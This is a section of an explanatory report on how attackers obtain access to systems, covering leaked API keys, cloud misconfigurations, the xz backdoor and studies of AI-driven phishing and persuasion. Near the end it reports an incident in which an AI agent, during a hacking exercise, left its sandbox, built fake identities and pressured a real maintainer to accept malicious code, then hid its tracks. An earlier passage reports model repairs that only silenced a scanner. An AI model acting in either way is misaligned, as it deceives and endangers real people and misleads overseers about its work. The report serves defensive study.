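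Leon works for Truffle Security, which makes a secret scanner. The company searched an archive of public web pages from November 2025 and found 2,863 live keys with this problem. One was on the website of a Google product and had been public since at least February 2023, before the Gemini service existed. A scanner that examined the page then would have correctly classified the key as harmless, because Google only later changed what the key could open.

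Google first told the researchers that this was intended behaviour, but reclassified it as a bug a week later, after they sent examples from Google's own sites. According to Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026), Gemini began rejecting unrestricted keys on 19 June 2026, and Google planned to stop accepting the old type of key entirely in September. By then users had reported large bills, including one of $82,000 in 48 hours. The bills are self-reported, but the number of exposed keys doesn't depend on them.

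This case is partly good news for defenders, because once Google accepted that there was a problem, it could protect thousands of customers without waiting for each to find and replace a key.

### Which remedies work

Automatic revocation has the best evidence behind it. Emailing the owners of the leaked certificates had failed, but revocation by the issuers worked. Google's new type of Gemini key similarly stops working soon after Google's systems detect a leak. This can also stop a legitimate program. In *Account blocked from generating standard API keys (AIza...) after leaked key incident*, a developer who had already deleted the leaked key complains that Google's restrictions were holding up an app on the day its testers were due to start. Revocation also does nothing until somebody notices the leak, and the Drift thieves had at least ten days before that happened.

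Short-lived credentials protect a system even when nobody notices a leak. If the hospital's backup script received a new key every night and each key expired after an hour, a copy from last year would be useless. GitGuardian recommends this approach but gives no figure for how much theft it prevents. A thief may still act within the hour, and the Drift thieves also took refresh tokens, which a program uses to get new access tokens when the old ones expire.

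The Snowflake thefts suggest that a second factor helps, because if it made no difference, some of the stolen accounts would probably have had one. To work out how much it helped, we would need to know how many of Snowflake's other customers used one. We also can't tell from the thefts whether phishing-resistant login is better than an ordinary code, because the thieves used passwords that had already leaked and didn't need to trick anyone into giving up a code. The case for phishing-resistant login rests on how it works and on Mandiant's finding that voice phishing is the leading way into cloud systems.

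Least privilege means giving each account only the permissions its work needs. It limits the damage from a leaked credential, though it doesn't prevent the leak. The Drift thieves also took tokens for reading email, but could reach only the few Google email accounts whose owners had connected them to Drift, not the rest of the company's mail. Likewise, a Google key restricted to maps would not have given access to Gemini.

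AI tools can look for passwords in chat messages and support cases, where they have no fixed format. They could also trace which programs use a key, write the necessary changes and test the new key before anyone cancels the old one. That would remove much of the work that makes owners hesitate to replace keys.

AI coding tools have also added to the leaks. GitGuardian found secrets in 3.2% of the public commits written with Anthropic's Claude Code in 2025, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. By December, Claude Code's rate had fallen to about that of human developers. But new AI services also require new keys, and the number of leaked keys for AI services rose 81% in a year, to nearly 1.3 million.

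Better tools don't settle every decision. An AI might establish that cancelling a key carries a 5% risk of stopping the hospital's backups for a night, but someone at the hospital has to decide whether to accept that risk. Someone also has to decide whether a chatbot is useful enough to justify letting its supplier read every client record. An organisation could delegate such decisions to an AI, but it would then have to trust the AI with powerful credentials of its own.

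### What near-peer defenders can do about stolen credentials

A defender's AI can find credentials in any code, message or file it has permission to read. It can't see a copy on a contractor's home computer, or in a criminal's private collection, until someone offers it for sale or uses it. Even when someone uses it, the AI may not recognize an attack, because an employee on holiday could also log in with the right password from an unfamiliar place.

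An AI defender's ability to fix the problem without someone else's decision depends mostly on who runs the defender. The issuer of a leaked key can cancel it at once, and a provider such as Snowflake can require a second factor from every user. An AI that works for the customer usually needs permission from whoever is responsible for the programs that use the key. The customer can give that permission in advance, at least for keys that could stop working without much harm.

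A working credential is as useful to a weak attacker as to a strong one, but a more capable attacker is better at getting credentials and sorting through them. The Drift thieves had to search records from hundreds of companies for usable keys, and a strong AI could do that much faster and try the keys immediately. A near-peer defender doesn't need to match that skill to cancel a key, but it has to cancel the key before the attacker uses it, and most of the keys in GitGuardian's test still worked after four years.

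## Misconfigured systems and insecure cloud deployments

Owners sometimes configure systems in ways that let an outsider in without a leaked key or any other credential. The simplest case is a public storage bucket, like the one that holds the hospital's backups.

Neither count of entry routes lists misconfiguration separately, and Verizon leaves out breaches caused by employees' errors. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026) cites industry analyses that attribute nearly 23% of cloud security incidents to incorrectly configured resources. The share of footholds is probably lower, because an "incident" may be an exposure that was fixed before any intruder arrived. In Mandiant's cloud cases, all routes outside the named categories together made up only 9%. Misconfigurations also help intruders who get in another way, as the lack of a second login factor did in the Snowflake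 thefts.

### How a correct program lets strangers in

Public storage is one of several common mistakes. Another is leaving open to the internet a management page that an administrator uses to control a device or service, as on the old modems in Verizon's scans. Some databases accept connections without a login, on the assumption that only trusted machines can reach them. If an engineer moves such a database to a cloud server and opens its network port for a test, anyone on the internet can read it. Some manufacturers ship every device with the same default password, printed in the manual, and rely on buyers to change it.

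Excessive permissions give an intruder more access once inside, though they don't let anyone in by themselves. Cloud services group permissions into roles, which a person or program can take on. Giving a program a broad role is quicker than working out exactly what it needs. Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas (2026), in *TerraProbe*, cite a survey that found administrator rights granted by default in 84.5% of code repositories for Terraform, the most widely used infrastructure-as-code tool. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) compared the permissions of real cloud applications with what their code needed. In 18.8% of the applications, an intruder could use some of the unnecessary permissions to gain further ones.

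### Settings that expose data only in combination

Suppose the hospital publishes the code of its appointment website and invites the public to propose improvements. A build server runs each proposed change to test it, and also installs new versions of the website. A separate program counts admissions for each ward.

| Setting | Reason for it | Link it creates |
|---|---|---|
| The build server runs any change that a member of the public proposes | Volunteers fix bugs | Stranger → build server |
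| The build server uses the "deploy" role | It installs new versions | Build server → deploy role |
| The deploy role can replace any of the hospital's programs | IT staff don't have to list them one by one | Deploy role → statistics program |
| The statistics program uses the "statistics" role | It needs access to data | Statistics program → statistics role |
| The statistics role can read patient records | It counts admissions | Statistics role → patient records |

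A permission graph represents each person, program, role and data store as a point and each permission as an arrow. Data is exposed if a path of arrows leads to it from the point representing a stranger. Here a stranger could propose a change that replaces the statistics program with one that copies out the records. The build server would run the replacement, and every program involved would work as written.

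Each setting has a sensible reason, and three different teams might have chosen them. Removing any one arrow breaks the path. The easiest fix is probably to limit the deploy role to the website. But a large organisation may have many thousands of arrows, and the person who adds one can't tell from that setting alone whether it completes a path.

Searching a finished graph is easy, since the time needed grows only in proportion to the number of points and arrows. Drawing the graph correctly is harder. According to *SkyEye* (2025), commercial tools flag single bad settings effectively but often can't model chains of several steps. A tool that reads only cloud permissions would also miss the first arrow in the example, because those permissions don't show that the build server runs strangers' code.

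### The Capital One breach

Capital One, an American bank, kept credit card applications on servers and storage that it rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS). It used a web application firewall, which filters requests before they reach a website. The indictment in the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Paige A. Thompson* (2021) sets out what prosecutors allege happened in 2019:

1. Thompson built scanners to find AWS customers whose firewall settings let commands from outside reach the server and run there.
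2. She sent commands that returned the credentials of a role belonging to the customer.
3. She used the role to list the customer's storage buckets.
4. She copied the files that the role had permission to read.

The Capital One files included personal information from about 100 million applicants. Prosecutors allege that the defendant took data from more than 30 organisations in all.

In a permission graph, this is a short path from a stranger to the firewall, to the firewall's role, and to the customer data. According to Infosec Institute's *Lessons learned*, the role could list and read every file in the storage buckets, which was more than the firewall needed. With a narrower role, the same firewall mistake might have exposed very little.

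Accounts differ on whether the first step was a misconfiguration. Amazon told Krebs on Security (2019) that the cause was a misconfigured firewall and not its own infrastructure, an explanation that also served Amazon's interests. Infosec Institute describes the first step as server-side request forgery, a weakness that lets an outsider make a server send requests the outsider chooses. That sounds more like a code flaw, although a bad setting can produce the same behaviour. In the later steps, which are clearer, the storage service gave the files to someone with valid credentials and permission to read them.

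Capital One's regulator, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, fined the bank $80 million for failing to assess the risks before moving to the cloud and failing to correct the deficiencies in time (OCC, 2020). According to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2020), the failures the regulator listed included the design of network security controls.

### No record of what the owner meant

A scanner can usually tell that something is wrong when a program crashes or lets a visitor read the whole database, but whether a setting is wrong depends on what the owner wanted. The hospital's deploy role may be able to replace every program because someone set it up in a hurry or because the night staff need to repair anything that fails, and the settings would be identical in both cases.

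An AI can often make a good guess at what people intended a setting to allow. A bucket called "patient-backups" shouldn't be public, and old emails or support tickets may explain an odd permission. But the engineer who chose the setting may have left without writing down the reason, and sometimes nobody at the hospital ever considered whether a build server should be able to replace the statistics program.

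Amazon partly avoids this problem by using a general rule in place of the owner's intention. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024) explains that Amazon wanted a definition of "public" that needed no information from the customer, so that customers could block public access with one click. Amazon assumes that a policy should name a limited number of trusted accounts, networks or users, and treats any access beyond them as public. This rule identifies a policy that admits any account in the world, but not one that still admits a supplier the hospital stopped using last year. For such cases, Amazon has a tool that lists the outsiders with access for the owner to review, which is much less work than writing a specification.

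#### Live systems that no longer match their files

The files that describe a company's cloud set-up are often the closest thing it has to a written record of how its systems should be configured, but the live systems come to differ from the files in ways that a scan of the files misses. *RIVA* (2026) lists causes including emergency repairs, automatic scaling and faults in the provider's own interfaces. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (2025) found through interviews with a major cloud provider that engineers also bypass the files when they tune performance or investigate a bug.

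A defender can compare the live settings with the files, but many of the differences are harmless. Bhagvanthakur (2026), in *Demo*, used more than 150 AWS set-ups to test a set of rules that sorts changes by severity. Filtering by severity cut alerts by 73%, but it also dropped 6% of the changes relevant to security.

None of this helps with a server that one department rented three years ago and forgot. It may have no file, and it may sit in a cloud account the IT department doesn't know about. An attacker can find it without the hospital's inventory by scanning internet addresses. The hospital can scan them too, but it has to work out which of the machines that respond are its own.

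### Proving that a policy keeps strangers out

Configuration is also much easier to verify than code. Proving how a large program will behave is hard, partly because it can loop and change its own data. An access policy is a list of rules without loops, so software can check every possible request at once.

Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, describe Zelkova, the tool Amazon built to do this. AWS denies access by default. It grants a request if at least one "allow" rule matches and no "deny" rule does. One of their examples is a policy for a university course's storage:

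- **Allow:** anyone can read any file in the folder cs240.
- **Deny:** students cannot read cs240/Answer.pdf.

Let *p* be the person or program making the request, *a* the action and *r* the file. In logic, ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The two rules become:

- Y₀: *a* = read ∧ *r* matches "cs240/*"
- Y₁: *a* = read ∧ *p* = students ∧ *r* = "cs240/Answer.pdf"

The whole policy is Y = Y₀ ∧ ¬Y₁, which is true for exactly those requests that AWS would grant.

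To find out whether an outsider could get in, Zelkova compares Y with a second policy, B, that sets the most access anyone should have. If only students and teaching assistants should have access, B is *p* = students ∨ *p* = assistants. A solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, then looks for a request that Y allows and B does not (Y ∧ ¬B). If it proves that no such request exists, the policy admits no outsiders. This policy allows many such requests. For example, a stranger could read the class roster, and also the exam answers, because the second rule denies those only to students.

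The advantage over searching for suspicious patterns is clearer in another of their examples. Two policies let anyone send messages to a queue, on condition that the message comes from one named source. They are identical except that the second has the prefix "ForAllValues" on its condition. The prefix changes the condition to "if the request has a source, it is the named one":

source exists ⇒ source = named source

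A request with no source automatically satisfies this, so anyone can send a message. A scanner that looks for the word "anyone" would treat the two policies alike, but Zelkova correctly marks only the second as open to the public.

Backes and colleagues found that Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds, although some policies could in principle take a solver impractically long. By 2018 Amazon was running it between a few million and tens of millions of times a day. Customers see the result as a "Public" or "Not Public" label on each bucket. Amazon also audits its own accounts with a system that assigns each violation to the responsible owner and closes the case once the owner fixes the policy.

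*Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, a conference talk whose speakers built a simplified version of Zelkova, argues that formal guarantees are probably more than the problem needs. If so, defenders could get most of what they need from simpler tools.

#### Several policies at once

Zelkova analyses one policy at a time, but access can depend on several. Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, give the example of a role called Ace, in account 111, that tries to read a photo in account 222's bucket. The bucket's policy allows account 111 but doesn't mention Ace, and Ace's policy allows it to read the bucket. AWS grants the request, because account 111 can pass its access to its roles. But checking the bucket's policy for Ace alone would return "no".

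Their newer tool combines the policies. As long as no rule denies the request, access in this example depends on:

Ace's policy allows it ∧ (the bucket allows Ace ∨ the bucket allows account 111)

The model matched the real AWS engine in all of the roughly 1,500 test cases. The tests also revealed two unusual cases that Amazon's documentation did not cover. The tool handles about two million requests a week, 99% of them within 349 milliseconds. In 2025 Amazon was using it internally and still building a version for customers.

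These tools can determine exactly which arrows belong in the part of a permission graph that AWS policies control. They don't check a modem's default password or another company's web software, and they can't stop an attacker who has a stolen key.

### How well language models check and repair settings

A language model can read the settings of many products, along with comments and file names that suggest what someone intended. The published tests used older models, much weaker than those available in 2026, so their results are better evidence of which parts of the task are hard than of what AI can do now.

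*Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?* (Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 430 infrastructure files from GitHub. Human reviewers had found weaknesses in 341 of them. When asked only to analyse the code for security, GPT-4o found 42% of the weaknesses and Gemini found 51%. With step-by-step instructions, Gemini found 67% and GPT-4o found more.

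They also give F1 scores, which fall when a checker misses weaknesses or raises false alarms. GPT-4o's score rose from 58% to 89% with the better prompt, and Gemini's from 66% to 74%. Together, the F1 scores and detection rates imply that about 6% of each model's reports were false alarms with the simple prompt. Gemini's share rose to about 17% with the better prompt. These estimates are rough because the published figures are rounded, but false alarms seem to have been a smaller problem than missed weaknesses.

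Detection rates varied widely by type of weakness. In a separate set of 169 short examples from the programming forum Stack Overflow, GPT-4o with the better prompt found 106 of 108 passwords and other secrets written into the code. It found only 7 of 19 cases where an account had administrator rights by default, down from 12 with the simple prompt. Nineteen cases is a small sample, but the result makes sense because a password is visible in the text, while judging whether an account has too much power requires knowing what the account is for.

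#### Repairs that only silence the alarm

Alsaid and colleagues gave three models Terraform files in which a conventional scanner had flagged a weakness, and asked for the smallest change that would fix it. They used 68 real modules and 28 with a planted defect. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite removed the scanner's warning in 83.3% of its 96 repairs. Where the files ran well enough to produce a plan of the cloud set-up, the researchers compared the plans from before and after the change. Only 14 of the real modules Gemini repaired could be compared this way, and 10 of them still had the weakness. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also left the weakness in more than half of the real modules that could be compared.

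In several cases, the model rewrote a policy so that the scanner no longer recognised an unlimited permission, but the permission remained. This is worse than no repair, because the owner now believes the problem is fixed.

They also found that only 10.4% of Gemini's repaired files passed a full scan for all known weaknesses. That looks even worse, but it is less fair to the models because the prompt had told the model to leave unrelated parts alone. The experiment also allowed only one attempt and gave the model no information about what the owner wanted.

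A solver-based tool like Zelkova could catch many of the false repairs by checking whether the new policy is less permissive than the old one. If a model's change was supposed to remove a permission but the solver finds the two policies equivalent, the repair has failed. For access policies, a fairly weak model paired with a solver that checks its changes could be more reliable than a stronger model alone.

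#### AI as a source of misconfigurations

Language models now write many of these files too. Firouzi and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Gemini 89 tasks that invited a mistake, such as a request to protect passwords with an outdated method. Only 7% of the results were fully secure. Explicitly telling the models to write secure code raised GPT-4o's rate to 17%, but Gemini's only to 8%.

It is hard to judge how insecure the models' infrastructure code is without giving people the same tasks. *Compared to What?* (2026) criticizes the research in general for lacking this human baseline. Without one, a high count of weaknesses could mean that the models make many mistakes, that they write more infrastructure per file, or that the scanner flags nearly everything.

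### The exposed Anthropic files

In March 2026, shortly before it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic left close to 3,000 unpublished files open to the internet. Nolan reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* (Fortune, 2026) that the files were in the system Anthropic used to publish its website. That system made every uploaded file public unless someone set it to private, and anyone who knew how to request unpublished files could get them without a login.

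The files included a draft announcement of the new model and details of a private retreat for chief executives. Anthropic blamed "human error in the CMS configuration" (the settings of its content management system) and said its AI tools had played no part. It also said the material did not involve customer data, AI systems or core infrastructure. It closed access to the files the day Fortune contacted it. Days later, Nolan (2026) reported that the company had also accidentally released about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code.

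So a company with one of the world's best code-scanning models can still have a basic misconfiguration. But nothing in the reporting suggests anyone had asked a model to check the publishing system. A simple program that requested each file without logging in and compared the results with the list of published pages would have found the problem, but nobody had thought to run such a check on an outside supplier's tool that held mostly logos and blog images.

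### What near-peer defenders can do about misconfigurations

A defender's AI can see most misconfigurations in the systems it has permission to inspect, and it can get exact answers about what access policies allow. It can't inspect a server that nobody has told it about, and it often can't tell whether the owner intended the access it finds.

Whether an AI defender can fix misconfigurations alone depends largely on decisions people make in advance. A cloud provider can make storage private by default, which prevents many mistakes for all its customers. A hospital can decide that only items on an approved list may be public, and let an AI close everything else immediately. Without such a rule, someone usually has to confirm each change, because closing access may stop something people rely on.

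Reading an open storage bucket takes no skill, so a stronger attacker gains little except finding it faster. Skill matters more when the attacker has to combine several permissions, but the defender can start with the whole permission graph, while an outsider has to discover it step by step. If a solver has proved that a policy admits no outsider, a more intelligent attacker can't find a request that gets past it, because none exists. The attacker would have to find a flaw in the program that enforces the policy or steal the credentials of someone the policy lets in.

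## Deceiving people into giving access

An attacker who can't find or steal a credential may get one by asking for it. Social engineering means getting access by deceiving or pressuring a person. One form of it, voice phishing, is the most common route into cloud systems in Mandiant's count. Social engineering works because every organisation has to give some people the power to let others in. The hospital's help desk restores access for doctors who have locked themselves out, so a caller who passes for one of them gets access too.

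### The main forms of deception

Criminals send crude phishing emails to thousands of people at once. In spear phishing, the attacker writes to one person and uses details about that person's work or colleagues to make the message believable.

A caller can pose as an employee and ask the help desk for a reset, or pose as the help desk and call an employee. *Seeking Counsel* (Reams, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a group that used phone calls to seek remote access to dozens of American legal, financial and professional firms between January and May 2026. Google describes another group, UNC6671, whose callers tell employees that their company is moving everyone to passkeys or updating its second login factor. The caller directs the employee to a fake page, where the employee types in a password and a code, and the caller uses them on the real site during the call. The story also gives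 the employee an innocent explanation for any security alert.

Some attackers invite the user to connect an application to a work account instead of asking for a password. The user logs in on the service's real page and clicks "allow", and the application receives an access token like the ones Drift held. A passkey doesn't prevent this, because the login is genuine. In 2025 a criminal group phoned companies that use Salesforce and talked employees into approving a doctored copy of one of Salesforce's own tools. Spies exploit legitimate sign-in features too. *Fake Conferences, OAuth and WhatsApp* (Paganini, 2026) reports on three groups with suspected links to Russia that use such features to get into the accounts of researchers, diplomats and defence staff.

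An attacker can also apply for a job. In July 2024 KnowBe4, an American security training company, disclosed that a software engineer it had hired was a North Korean using a stolen American identity. He had passed four video interviews and a background check. The company noticed when the laptop it had sent him started loading malware. A fraudulent employee like this receives a real account, so the login system has nothing to detect.

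A stranger can earn an open-source project's trust by doing useful work, without a job interview, so a patient attacker can keep contributing until the project trusts them.

### The xz backdoor

Nearly every version of the Linux operating system includes XZ Utils, a set of tools for compressing data. For years one unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained the tools. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him small, useful improvements.

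In spring 2022, posters using other names complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow. One of them, Jigar Kumar, said that nothing would improve until the project had a new maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, that xz was an unpaid hobby, and that Jia Tan might take a bigger role. These posters had almost no other presence online, and whoever controlled Jia Tan probably invented them. By the start of 2023 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and from March of that year he published the releases. Nobody has publicly established who he was.

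The attack came in February 2024, in version 5.6.0. It targeted the program that administrators use to log in to Linux servers remotely. That program doesn't need xz, but several Linux distributions had modified it so that it also loaded xz's library. The hidden code intercepted part of the login check to let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on the server without an account.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who also works on the PostgreSQL database, found it by accident while measuring the speed of another program. He noticed that remote logins were using too much processing power and taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings on 29 March 2024. By then the hidden code had reached test versions of Debian, Fedora and other distributions, but not the stable versions that most servers run. If it had gone unnoticed for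 a few more months, it might have reached a large share of the world's servers.

#### Why reviewers of the source missed it

Jia Tan put most of the hostile code in two test data files, in a form that a reviewer wouldn't read. Compression tools are tested on damaged and odd-looking files, so two more files of apparent nonsense attracted no attention. The instructions for extracting the code and building it into the library were in the package that Jia Tan published for each release, but not in the public source repository. Release packages normally contain some extra build files, so this difference wasn't suspicious either.

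He had also weakened the automatic checks. In 2023 he got Google's free fuzzing service to test xz with one feature switched off, giving a plausible technical reason. The hidden code later relied on that feature.

An AI scanner might do better than human reviewers did, because it could compare every release package with the repository and investigate each difference, which is tedious for people. But the file ratings in the scan by Carlini and colleagues would probably have put test data near the bottom. Looking for mistakes is also the wrong approach, because xz did what its maintainer wanted. The project relied on a trusted maintainer to review changes and catch hostile ones, and the attacker had become that maintainer.

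### Trials of AI phishing

Researchers can't ethically have an AI steal from real employees to measure how many it deceives. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* gives this as a reason for asking people only to rate AI-written emails. Most other trials use volunteers, role-play or harmless requests.

The best-known early result comes from Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They recruited 101 people around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly divided them into four groups. Ordinary phishing emails got 12% of recipients to click a link. Emails by human experts and fully automated AI emails each got 54%, and AI emails with some human help got 56%. The AI tool first searched the web for each person's projects and colleagues, and the profiles it built were accurate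 and useful in 88% of cases.

With about 25 people in each group, the true rates for the AI and the experts could easily differ by 20 percentage points. The comparison was also uneven, because the experts wrote one email for their whole group while the AI wrote a separate one for each person. But this difference reflects AI's practical advantage, which is that it makes researching every target individually practical. The study tested 2024 models, so the result shows how early AI reached this level more than how good it is now.

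In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues connected a language model to speech software and had it phone 240 volunteers playing employees of an invented company. The AI got sensitive information from 52% of them overall, from 77% of those given no warning about such calls, and from 33% of those given the strongest warning. Each success cost between $0.50 and $1.16. The volunteers were giving away made-up secrets, which must have made them less careful, so the fall from 77% to 33% is more informative than either number alone.

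*Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent and much larger voice study, with a survey experiment of 4,100 people and interviews with another 12. The main finding is given in the title of an online summary, apparently of the same experiment, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*. Listeners correctly identified AI voices 70.3% of the time but human voices only 24.3% to 45.8% of the time, so they mistook more than half of the real people for AI. They had become suspicious of every caller without being able to tell which ones were AI, which at work would mean distrusting the real help desk too.

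Of the trials, *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, came closest to showing an AI gaining access to a computer system. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged text messages with two partners, without knowing that one was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). The human partners had six hours of training and chatted as part of their ordinary jobs, so they were probably less skilled than professional criminals. Still, some volunteers installed software because a stranger asked them to, and persuading an employee to do that would be enough to get into many companies.

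The same researchers interviewed 34 people who had worked inside scam operations. All of them reported using ChatGPT daily, mainly to polish, translate and draft messages, but none described a fully automated scam. The main obstacle to full automation was cost, because the trafficked workers who did most of the chatting were still cheaper than the AI.

### Winning an argument and getting into a system

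*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released as a preprint in June 2026) provides the strongest evidence that AI now beats skilled people at persuasion. It covers 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first experiment, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and been paid to research them for about eight hours. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

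In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence on average, and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Hackenburg's participants had volunteered for a conversation and had no rule against changing their minds, whereas a help-desk clerk usually has a rule for resets. The caller has to get the clerk to break it or to believe that a false identity satisfies it. A reset also depends entirely on who is asking, which nobody needs to verify when hearing an argument about tax policy. The sums at stake in the research were also tiny.

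The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved, whether or not the claims were true. A phone call limits both sides to the speed of speech, so much of the AI's advantage might disappear there, though an AI could still make thousands of calls at once.

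When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline is less reassuring for computer security than for elections, because an intruder needs the clerk to agree only once.

### AI agents that pressed a real maintainer

In July 2026 an AI tried something similar to the xz attack on its own initiative. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given AI agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network. It had switched off the developers' safety filters and left the agents connected to the internet so they could download tools. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet, spread across 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of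 these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent people files and messages meant to get them or their AI coding tools to run harmful code.

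The maintainer refused. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone or forbidden it to do so. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions had also led the agent to believe it could solve the exercise only by going outside it, though AISI saw similar behaviour in some runs with correct instructions. AISI is unsure how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people, according to a passage from its technical report quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog.

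One failed attempt is little evidence of how often such attempts would work, but it does show that a current model will come up with the method unprompted. The agent also rushed, with all the incidents taking place between 25 and 28 July, whereas Jia Tan spent more than two years earning Collin's trust. An AI that could keep up several helpful identities for years, in hundreds of projects at once, would be much harder to refuse.

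### Training employees

Many organisations respond to phishing by training their staff. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an eight-month test of such training in 2023 on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system. The hospital system sent each employee a simulated phishing email about once a month. Those who clicked the link saw one of four kinds of training page, except for a control group, who saw only an error message.

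Trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. Click rates did not differ significantly by how recently someone had completed the compulsory annual security course. The subject of the email mattered far more. 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, and 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the holiday policy.

This is partly because people ignored the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and of those who clicked, fewer than a quarter formally completed the page. Employees who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

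Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once. The average email fooled about 13% of its recipients. If everyone had been equally likely to click, about 65% would have done so, which isn't far above the actual figure. So the hospital couldn't have solved the problem by finding a small group of gullible employees. In an organisation of 20,000 people, even the least successful email would get more than 350 clicks.

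A click doesn't always give an intruder access, and the hospital had set its filters to let the test emails through. The trial also covered only email. The volunteers in the phone experiment by Figueiredo and colleagues did respond to warnings, but those warnings came just before the call, not months earlier.

### Removing the secret and checking the caller

Passkeys work better than training because the employee has no reusable code to reveal. Attackers have responded by targeting passkey set-up. Okta's *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment* describes callers who lead employees through a convincing imitation of Microsoft's set-up page. While the employee believes they are registering a passkey, the caller registers their own on the employee's account. In Woollacott's *Google issues warning over ShinyHunters-branded vishing campaigns*, a security expert recommends tighter controls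 on the help desk and the enrolment of new login factors.

A call-back rule closes part of this gap. The clerk hangs up and rings the number already in the employee's record, and an employee who gets a call from "the help desk" hangs up and rings the help desk's known number. Caller ID isn't enough, because UNC6671's callers have rung employees on their personal mobiles and have sometimes faked the help desk's real number, according to PYMNTS's *Hackers Spoof IT Helpdesk Numbers to Steal Enterprise Cloud Data*. Faking the number on an incoming call doesn't redirect an outgoing one, so the call-back would still reach the real help desk. The rule fails if the attacker has taken over the employee's phone number or persuaded someone to change the record first.

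Under a two-person rule, a second employee must approve a risky action. If two clerks decide independently whether to approve a reset, a caller who can persuade each of them 20% of the time succeeds 4% of the time, but one who can persuade each of them 80% of the time still succeeds 64% of the time. The rule is much stronger if the second person has to check something the caller can't influence, such as whether the doctor is standing at the ward desk with an identity card. In open source, the second person may not be real. Jia Tan's apparent supporters included a "Hans Jansen", who contributed code that the backdoor later used and then urged Debian to adopt the new version.

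None of the trials above tested these rules, so the argument for them rests on how they work. The rules also create a problem in emergencies. If a doctor loses her phone at three in the morning and needs patient records immediately, a hospital that allows no exceptions may harm a patient. If it does allow exceptions, attackers will claim to qualify for them.

### AI on the defender's side of the conversation

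AI can screen messages before an employee sees them. In 2024 Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97.25% of 363 phishing emails. It flagged none of the 18 legitimate emails in the test, but with so few, the true false-alarm rate could have been as high as 15%. Newer models are presumably better. At Claude 3.5 Sonnet's detection rate, though, an attacker who sends 100 emails has a 94% chance of getting at least one through, assuming each email's chance is independent of the others.

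Slow deception is harder to screen because each message looks harmless on its own. Popular safety filters flagged none of the romance-scam conversations, according to *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026). A filter reading Jia Tan's 2022 emails would have found polite messages about data compression. Labelling messages as AI-written may not help much either, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that such labels don't make the messages less persuasive.

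A defender's AI can screen a phone call if it can hear the conversation. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) describes a system that follows a suspicious call and predicts what the caller will say next, so that the listener can see how the scam is developing. Such a system can't help with calls on a personal mobile that the company doesn't monitor.

An AI could also replace the clerk. *VAmoS Bench* (2026) tested eleven AI phone agents in banking scenarios, with three calls each.

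| What the caller tried | Calls the agents passed, out of 33 |
|---|---|
| Invoking a branch manager to bypass the checks | 33 |
| Pressure involving a bank employee | 32 |
| Spoken instructions meant to hijack the AI | 32 |
| Claiming to have passed the checks already | 29 |
| Asking which of the details was wrong | 13 |
| Failing the checks repeatedly | 11 |
| Fishing for a name or address | 11 |

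The agents almost never gave in to pressure, the weakness one would most expect in a human clerk. But they often leaked information that could help a caller pass the checks on the next attempt. These leaks should be easier to fix than human deference to authority, because the software could withhold the customer's details from the AI and return only "pass" or "fail".

### How much a better persuader gains

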